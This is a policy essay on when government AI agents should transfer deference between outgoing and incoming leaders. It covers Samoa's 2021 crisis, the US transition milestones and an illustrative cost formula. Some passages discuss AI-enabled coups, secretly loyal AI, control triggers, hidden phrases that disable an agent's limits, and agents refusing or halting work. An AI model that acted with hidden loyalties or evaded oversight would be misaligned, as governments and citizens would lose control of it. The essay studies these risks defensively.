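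At about 5 p.m., FAST's 26 members met in a marquee next to the building. The clerk of parliament had gone home, so they appointed one of their own lawyers, a former attorney-general, as acting clerk. They chose a Speaker, who took his oath before a notary. Fiame Naomi Mata'afa took the oath as prime minister. The old government ignored the ceremony and stayed in office.

The courts took 60 days to give a final answer. On 28 June the Supreme Court held that the ceremony was unlawful, mainly because the head of state had not been there, but ordered parliament to meet within seven days. The head of state replied that the court had no power to give that order and named a date in August. On 23 July, three judges of Samoa's Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *Attorney General v Latu* (2021). They found that 26 members were enough for a valid meeting and that it could be held in a marquee.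 They also held that the head of state had a duty to administer the oaths, but that his part was ceremonial, so someone else could do it if he refused.

The judges declared that FAST had been the lawful government since 24 May. They also validated everything the caretaker government had done up to the judgment. Any later acts in its name would have no effect, and the people responsible for them would be personally liable. The new ministers soon met the heads of government departments, according to RNZ Pacific (2021).

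An AI agent in one of those departments would have had no good option. If it had switched to Fiame on 24 May, the final judgment would have vindicated it, but it would have defied the latest court ruling for almost four weeks. If it had stayed with the HRPP until 23 July, it would have followed the wrong government for two months, although the court later made that legally harmless. Staying with the HRPP was probably the better choice, because courts often protect people who dealt in good faith with whoever was in charge. But it would also have given the HRPP the delay it wanted. Strict limits on caretaker powers would have made that delay less valuable.

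The news could also have misled an AI agent about the ruling. The judges found the ceremony lawful in itself and said there was no need to consider the doctrine of necessity, which lets a court accept an otherwise unlawful act to keep the state running. RNZ's *Samoa court declares FAST party new government* (2021) reported that they had relied on that doctrine. FAST was the new government either way, but an agent that had to work out what the ruling meant for earlier decisions should have read the judgment.

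### Matching the American milestones

| US milestone | Nearest parliamentary equivalent | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Election day | General election | Voters choose a parliament, and caretaker limits may already apply |
| Projection and concession | The same | A defeated prime minister who concedes may resign within hours, which ends their authority |
| GSA ascertainment | No close equivalent. In Britain, the prime minister authorises opposition talks with the civil service | The talks take place before the vote, so nobody has to identify a winner |
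| State certification | Official results in each constituency | They name members of parliament, not a prime minister |
| Electors' vote | In Germany, the Bundestag's vote for chancellor. None in Britain, Australia or New Zealand | The president normally appoints the chancellor the same day |
| Count in Congress | None. A first confidence vote is the closest | It usually comes after the new government has taken office, and can remove it |
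| End of the president's term | The prime minister's resignation | It has no fixed date |
| Start of the new president's term | Appointment by the head of state | The old government normally stays until then |

A transfer of power takes eleven weeks in the United States but can take a single morning in Britain, and most of the American steps in between have no British counterpart. The caretaker convention has no real American counterpart, only the advice to agency staff about leaving the next administration some freedom.

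Parliamentary systems also differ in whether they allow a gap between governments. In New Zealand, the prime minister advises the governor-general to accept the ministers' resignations only when the new government takes its oaths, according to Democratic Audit's *What will the long term impact of the Cabinet Manual be?* (2015). The governor-general therefore always has ministers. In Britain, the office of prime minister is briefly vacant because the old prime minister resigns at one audience and the new one takes office at the next. An AI agent that works for more than one government would need to know which practice applies.

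### Appointment as a trigger

Appointment transfers the full authority of a prime minister or chancellor, so it meets the first test as clearly as noon on 20 January does in the United States. Individual ministers may take office a little later. In Britain, some do so when the king hands them their seals, so a department can be without its new minister for a few hours after the new prime minister takes office.

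An appointment is hard to reverse in court, and Samoa is a rare case in which judges had to decide whether one was valid. Parliament can reverse an appointment more easily. In Portugal, the president reappointed Pedro Passos Coelho in October 2015, parliament rejected his government 11 days later, and his rival António Costa took over before the end of November. Switching to Passos Coelho's new government would still have been correct, because he had the powers of the office while he held it. But an agency shouldn't assume that a new prime minister will stay in office for years.

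An incumbent in a parliamentary system can do far more to delay a successor's appointment than an American president, whose term ends at noon on January 20. British prime ministers choose when to resign after an unclear result, and may wait to see whether the new parliament will support them. Coalition talks can take months, and a few rebels in a secret ballot can delay a German chancellor's election. The head of state can also obstruct an appointment, as Samoa's did. Most of these delays are legitimate negotiation, and an AI system should not punish them by switching its deference early. But the delays are a good reason to limit what it will do for a caretaker in the meantime.

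An AI system can usually verify an appointment quickly, since palaces and governors-general announce appointments within minutes and television covers them live. But the date isn't known in advance, so an agency can't set an expiry date for the incumbent's authority months ahead, as it could for a president. Someone has to enter the change on the day, often within an hour or two, and possibly without an election beforehand. The agency should rely on the announcement from the head of state's office and confirm it against a second official source, because a department's social media account can be wrong.

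## Should one date govern everything, or should deference change in stages?

A new prime minister gains all the powers of the office on appointment, so a single switch suits a parliamentary system fairly well. The American handover is harder to fit to one date. The events early enough to help the winner prepare give the winner no power to command, and that power transfers only on the last day of the transition. An agency can accept this and switch its AI systems once, or it can change what they do for each side at different points.

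### The milestones side by side

The table applies the same four tests to every milestone. The days are those left before noon on 20 January 2029.

| Milestone | Days left | Authority it transfers | How final it is | Who can delay or distort it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 74 | None | The lead can change for weeks | Slow or partial counts can mislead | The date, but not the winner |
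| Projection or concession | 74 or fewer | None, though a concession brings eligibility for support | Whoever made it can withdraw it | News organisations, or the loser | Projections easily, concessions with difficulty |
| GSA recognition | 69 at the five-day mark | Eligibility for offices, money and access | The GSA can change it | The GSA's administrator, within limits | Usually |
| State certificates | 38 | None | Courts can replace them until the electors meet | Governors, county boards and litigants | Yes, by adding up the states |
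| Electors' vote | 32 | None | Congress can still reject votes | A few electors, or one state in a close race | Yes, perhaps days later |
| Count in Congress | 14 | None | Almost final | A large minority can slow it, and majorities in both houses can change it | Yes |
| Noon on 20 January | 0 | All the president's powers | Final for the outgoing president | Nobody can delay the end of the term | The time, but not the name |
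| Appointment of a prime minister | No fixed date | All the powers of the office | Courts rarely reverse it, but parliament can | The incumbent, coalition parties and the head of state | Yes, on the day |

In the American rows, the winner gains no power as the result becomes more certain. An agent built to switch when the result is certain would therefore switch at least two weeks before one built to switch when the law transfers power.

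The people who can interfere also differ by milestone. One appointee can hold up GSA recognition, while slowing the count takes a fifth of the members of each house. An agency that uses several milestones depends on more people, but each of them controls less.

### What does it cost to switch early, or to wait?

For any one function, such as briefing the winner's team or obeying orders, the choice depends on whether switching early does more harm (p·E + d·K) than waiting until inauguration (d·W).

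- p is the chance that the named winner never takes office.
- E is the harm if that happens.
- d is the number of days left until inauguration.
- K is the daily harm of bypassing the lawful incumbent.
- W is the daily harm of excluding the winner.

All the numbers below are invented, including the units of harm. They illustrate which assumptions most affect the answer and are not estimates.

| Function | p | E | d | K | W | Cost of switching early | Cost of waiting |
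|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | 0.01 | 10 | 74 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 74 |
| Command | 0.01 | 5,000 | 74 | 50 | 1 | 3,750 | 74 |

The case for giving the winner's team early access to briefings is much stronger than the case for waiting. Describing a programme to someone who never takes office does little harm, and the incumbent loses nothing when the team reads about it.

Switching early does less expected harm whenever p·E is less than d × (W − K), which for briefings means less than 74. With a 1 per cent chance of error, the harm of briefing the wrong person would have to exceed 7,400 to reverse the result. Harm that large is far-fetched for a grants programme, but perhaps not for the names of undercover agents. The threshold is much lower in a disputed election. If p is 0.5, as it might have been during the Florida recount, E only has to exceed 148. An agency might therefore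 brief both sides on ordinary programmes during a recount and hold back its most sensitive files.

Early access also stops being worthwhile if K rises to about 1, which could happen if the winner's requests took the agent away from the incumbent's work. Russ Vought made roughly this complaint about his budget staff in 2020. The complaint is weaker for software, because an agency can run a second copy.

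Being surer of the winner doesn't justify switching command early. Even if p is zero, switching early does 3,700 units of harm, compared with 74 for waiting, because nearly all the harm comes from bypassing a lawful president for 74 days. The result would reverse only if K fell from 50 to about 0.3 or W rose from 1 to about 51. W might reach that level for a few days in an emergency, as it arguably did in New Zealand in 1984, but there the incumbent kept command and carried out the winner's decision.

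K is the most doubtful number in the formula because using it assumes that disobeying a lawful president is a harm that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Many lawyers would object that the law fixes the length of a term so that nobody has to weigh the two. If they are right, the formula is useful only for questions the law leaves open.

One of those is when an agent should start sending the incumbent's irreversible acts to a second official for review. An agency could start this at any milestone, so the formula needs one more term. Starting with d days left costs p·E + d·K, plus W for each of the days that have already passed since the vote. Here W is the daily harm of leaving such acts unreviewed, and K is the daily cost of the extra checking. E is the harm of having treated a president as defeated who then keeps the office. Suppose that E is 100, K is 0.4 and W is 1, again with invented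 numbers:

| Review starts | Days left | p, ordinary year | Cost, ordinary year | p, close year | Cost, close year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November, five-day mark | 69 | 0.01 | 33.6 | 0.3 | 62.6 |
| 19 December, electors' vote | 32 | 0.002 | 55.0 | 0.02 | 56.8 |
| 6 January, count | 14 | 0.001 | 65.7 | 0.005 | 66.1 |
| 20 January, noon | 0 | 0 | 74.0 | 0 | 74.0 |

The review should start early in an ordinary year, but in a close year it is slightly better to wait for the electors, because p has fallen so far by then. If E were 50, though, starting at the five-day mark would be better in both years.

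E drops out if the review doesn't depend on naming a winner. An agency could send every irreversible commitment for review from the fifth day after any presidential election, and stop once it was clear that the incumbent had won. That would cost 32.6 in either kind of year. The drawback is some needless checking whenever the incumbent wins.

The formulas leave out how people would respond to the rule. Once a milestone limits the incumbent, the incumbent has more reason to contest it, so p is no longer fixed. Harm also rarely builds up evenly from day to day. For example, the five-year funding agreement does nearly all of its damage to the next government's freedom on the day it is signed.

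### Four ways to set the switch

The simplest design is a single switch at inauguration. The agent works for the incumbent's appointees in everything until noon on 20 January, then for the new president's. This matches the law on command and gives engineers one date to test. But it also lets the incumbent's side decide how much the winner's team learns before then, and nothing slows commitments it makes in its last week. Neither problem matters much in a cooperative handover, since outgoing officials can approve access for the winner's team.

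A single switch at state certification or the count would give the winner between two and six weeks of the agent's full support. The main advantage is that the result is official by then, and a defeated president could no longer use the agent to bind the next government. But the agency's human staff would still have to obey the incumbent, so if an appointee gave the same order to an official and to the agent, only the official would carry it out. A single switch would work better where official confirmation itself puts the winner in office, as it did in South Korea in 2025.

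A staged change handles these functions on separate dates. The winner's team gets access soon after the vote, the agent becomes more careful with the incumbent's irreversible acts once the result is certified, and command changes at inauguration. Each change then happens close to the point where waiting becomes worse than changing. However, this design is more complicated because it needs several triggers and a workable definition of "irreversible", and officials have to remember which stage they are in.

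An agency could also avoid switching deference between people by making its AI agents defer to offices and the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, take this approach to the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a person and would break the law for them. They want Congress to fund government agents only if the government first shows, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They would probably exempt low-risk work such as writing leaflets for national parks.

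*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also proposes that, where possible, a government's AI should follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution it works in, and refuse those that serve the private or political interests of a person or party. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions a more modest requirement, that such systems not help undermine the constitutional order, but says this is also hard to assess.

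Deference to offices handles a death, a resignation or a removal without a special rule. It does little for a winner who wants information, and it still allows lawful but unwelcome contracts. However, it can be combined with a staged change. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) presents the wider effort to make AI operate by legal rules and methods as a complement to other safeguards.

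### An order to delete records in December

Suppose that on 20 December 2028 one of the incumbent's appointees tells the grants agent to delete the drafts and emails behind the five-year funding agreement.

A federal agency may generally destroy its records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. If no schedule allows the deletion, the order is unlawful, and the agent should refuse it under all four designs, in June as well, because deference covers only lawful directions. The designs give different answers when the schedule leaves the agency a choice, for example by letting it destroy drafts once it no longer needs them.

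If the agent switched its deference all at once at inauguration, it would accept the appointee's judgement that the agency had finished with the drafts, and delete them. The new administration would inherit the agreement without the reasoning behind it.

If the agent had switched on 13 December, when the state certificates were due, it would have asked the winner's team, who would presumably have told it to keep everything. That would save the drafts, but it would also let people who hold no office decide what a federal agency does with its files, and they could order deletions too. An agent due to switch at the count would still be following the appointee on 20 December, so it would delete the drafts.

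Under a staged change, the winner's team might already have read the drafts, if its agreement with the White House allowed this. Because the electors voted on 19 December, the agent would now send the order to a records officer or an agency lawyer and delete the files only if that person approved. Storing them in the meantime would cost almost nothing. One argument for starting this review stage earlier is that if the appointee had given the order on 8 December, the agent would have deleted the drafts without review.

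An agent that defers to offices and law would check that the appointee's post has authority over these files, that the schedule covers them, and that no court or congressional committee has demanded them. Under Davidson and colleagues' proposed test of purpose, it would also refuse to delete the drafts if the appointee said that the new people mustn't see them. An appointee who knew about the test would not give that reason, and the agent would probably delete the drafts.

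The order might extend to the agent's own logs, which could be the only evidence of what the appointee asked for. Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of the government's AI use and designating them as federal records. The supplier may not have a copy, because government contracts often bar AI companies from retaining any data.

### Does limiting the incumbent usurp the voters' choice?

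The incumbent also won an election, for a term that lasts until noon on 20 January. An AI that slows the incumbent's orders in the last weeks of that term effectively shortens it, without authority from the voters or a court.

An AI that refuses an illegal order takes away nothing the president was entitled to. O'Keefe et al. (2025) point out that under ordinary agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, agents have to obey only lawful instructions. A contract to do something illegal is unenforceable, and agents are personally liable for illegal acts they were told to carry out. They also argue that law already shapes the design of other artificial bodies. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. The Constitution divides power so that, for instance, it is hard for one branch to imprison someone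 unlawfully.

Relying on punishment afterwards would work badly, particularly at the end of a term. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists immunity, the prospect of pardons and governments' habit of paying their officials' legal costs among the reasons that liability is a weak check on government. Few of the more than forty scholars at the workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones, though they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents.

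Plain obedience isn't neutral either, because a president whose agencies run on obedient agents would have more practical power in the last eleven weeks of the term than any earlier president had. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. It adds that the slowness of a large bureaucracy has always limited what leaders can impose, and that AI could remove much of that slowness. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI describes five ways AI could expand presidential power using technology that governments already have.

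Designers can't avoid taking a position on this. Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that once a country has automated its government and army, it will have determined, deliberately or not, whom they support in a constitutional crisis.

The reply is much weaker for lawful orders. It is a poor reason for an AI to deliberately delay a legal grant that officials used to be slow. A second review should be required by someone with authority, such as Congress, or the incumbent's own administration if it acts before anyone knows who will lose. The incumbent's side should also keep the final decision. If nobody with authority has required a review, the objection succeeds and the agent should carry out the order.

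### Can whoever controls the trigger withhold it?

NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is normally sensible, but in a disputed handover the incumbent's officials could use it to take corrective action against an agent for recognising the winner.

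Letting the developer decide when the system switches its deference would move the problem to a company. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that the constitutional language Anthropic uses for its model's rules risks obscuring who has power over the model's behaviour and who answers for it. An agency that relied on a supplier's published principles to set the timing would have the same trouble working out whom to hold responsible.

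Clear rules can also help someone who wants to abuse them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) develops a formal model in which a government designs oversight for its AI and sees the consequences only after power changes hands. Administrators make AI manageable by turning broad laws into specific criteria that they can check. After a change of government, the new insiders can study those criteria for ways around them, often while staying formally within the law. A published trigger has this weakness, since an incumbent can see exactly which record to delay. Keeping the trigger secret would probably be worse, because nobody outside the agency could tell whether the agent had followed its rule.

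The usual remedy is to divide control. For large groups of autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve an order, with more approvals for bigger changes of aims, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders. They also want several suppliers, in case one has tampered with its product. In the interview with Filan, Davidson imagines one company's system operating a military robot while a rival company's system can shut it down. A civilian agency could require a second system, run by an outside institution, to confirm a new president's name against the official record before any permissions change.

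Requiring two approvals lets either party block the change and leave the old settings in place. The two approvals should therefore apply only to naming a successor, while the incumbent's authority lapses automatically at noon.

If deference changes in stages, obstructive officials have more events they can interfere with, but less to gain from interfering with each. Someone who delayed the General Services Administration's recognition of the winner could deprive the winner of some briefings, but would not affect who takes command in January.

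### Should an AI interpret election law?

Congress has never defined some phrases in election law, such as "regularly given" as applied to electoral votes. An AI that had to interpret them during a dispute would have influence that no machine has had before.

Some evidence suggests that language models aren't ready for this. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a law's words, and some have consulted language models about it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this practice in controlled experiments and found that the models' answers were not robust and correlated at best moderately with people's answers to similar questions. Newer models may well do better, but an agency running thousands of copies of a model would need all of them to read a disputed phrase the same way.

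Making the agent more skilled would not settle whose reading it should adopt. Davidson and colleagues consider training an AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but this would let drafters smuggle in intentions that nobody else could see in the text. An AI could instead predict what a court or a special committee would decide, but that body could then seize power. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the government, but a fully deferential AI would obey it. A third option is for the AI to judge for itself what the text reasonably means, but it might then act on a loophole nobody had noticed.

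In the interview with Filan, Davidson suggests predicting how Supreme Court justices would rule if they acted in good faith. Filan objects that good faith is hard to define, and Davidson answers that an AI, like a person, can work with a fuzzy idea. That may be true in general, but a fuzzy idea of good faith would be little help in a close election. In 2000, the justices split five to four over whether Florida could continue its recount, and most of the country's lawyers could not have agreed on what good faith required.

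An agent can avoid most of this by looking up official decisions instead of making its own. Supporters of law-following AI say one advantage of law over morality is that law has "established processes" for settling disputes about its meaning, as the Lawfare proceedings put it. The agent doesn't need a theory of valid certification to see that a governor has signed a certificate or that a court has replaced it.

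Some uncertain cases will remain. *Law-Following AI 1* proposes a system that detects when its uncertainty about the law is too high and refers the question to a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another program. In a handover, it matters whom that lawyer works for, because an agency's lawyers answer to the president. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it wouldn't, but want those arguments to be airtight given the current Supreme Court. An agency could reduce the problem by naming, before the election, the court or official whose answer will count for each kind of dispute.

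Testing can't fully show that an agent would behave well, because an agent that has handled two ordinary inaugurations correctly has still never faced the situation people worry about. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also ask how anyone can be sure that an agent follows the law just as strictly when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase switches off its limits.

### When a milestone is missed or disputed

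An AI system should not treat a milestone as reached until it happens, however obvious the result seems, but a missed milestone should not delay the later ones. If the GSA never settles on a single candidate, the count in Congress can still identify the winner, and the incumbent's authority still ends at noon.

When two authorities disagree about whether a milestone has occurred, the agent should follow the one legally responsible for that act, subject to any binding court order. A campaign's announcement, a president's post on social media or a legal memo written for one side doesn't count. If this still leaves two plausible answers, the agent should give neither claimant anything new until a court or legislature resolves the dispute. The table gives the main cases.

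| Problem | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a clear win five days after the vote | Give both eligible teams the same briefings, as the 2022 rules on transition support allow |
| A state misses the certification deadline or produces two certificates | Leave that state out of the total until a court order or the National Archives' record settles it |
| Congress hasn't finished the count by 20 January | Stop following the incumbent at noon, and follow whoever the succession rules put in charge |
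| Two people claim to be president after noon | Leave the entry for president blank, continue work that officials had already approved, and hold new decisions that need a president |
| Two governments claim office in a parliamentary system | Stay with the last government that nobody disputed, limit it to caretaker business, and obey the latest court ruling |

Stopping work can help one side as much as obeying it would. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only about 10 per cent of AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Anthropic points out that refusing is always compatible with the absolute limits on its Claude models, because those limits restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent harm by others. It also warns that too much refusal has serious drawbacks. That position is reasonable for a single conversation,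 but if every AI agent in a government refused to act on the same morning, whoever already controlled the buildings would probably win.

The agency should therefore write down beforehand which activities will continue during a dispute. Besides approved payments and air defence, the list should include preserving records and doing whatever the courts and Congress need to settle the dispute, such as delivering documents they have asked for. Irreversible actions not on the list can wait.

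The agent should also report the dispute to people in more than one institution, because the official who would normally receive its report may be a party to it. Forethought suggests sending automatic alerts about suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies such as congressional committees, and an agency could use the same channel to report conflicting claims to office. With a full log of the agent's actions in the meantime, a court could decide afterwards which to uphold, as Samoa's judges did for the caretaker government's acts in 2021.
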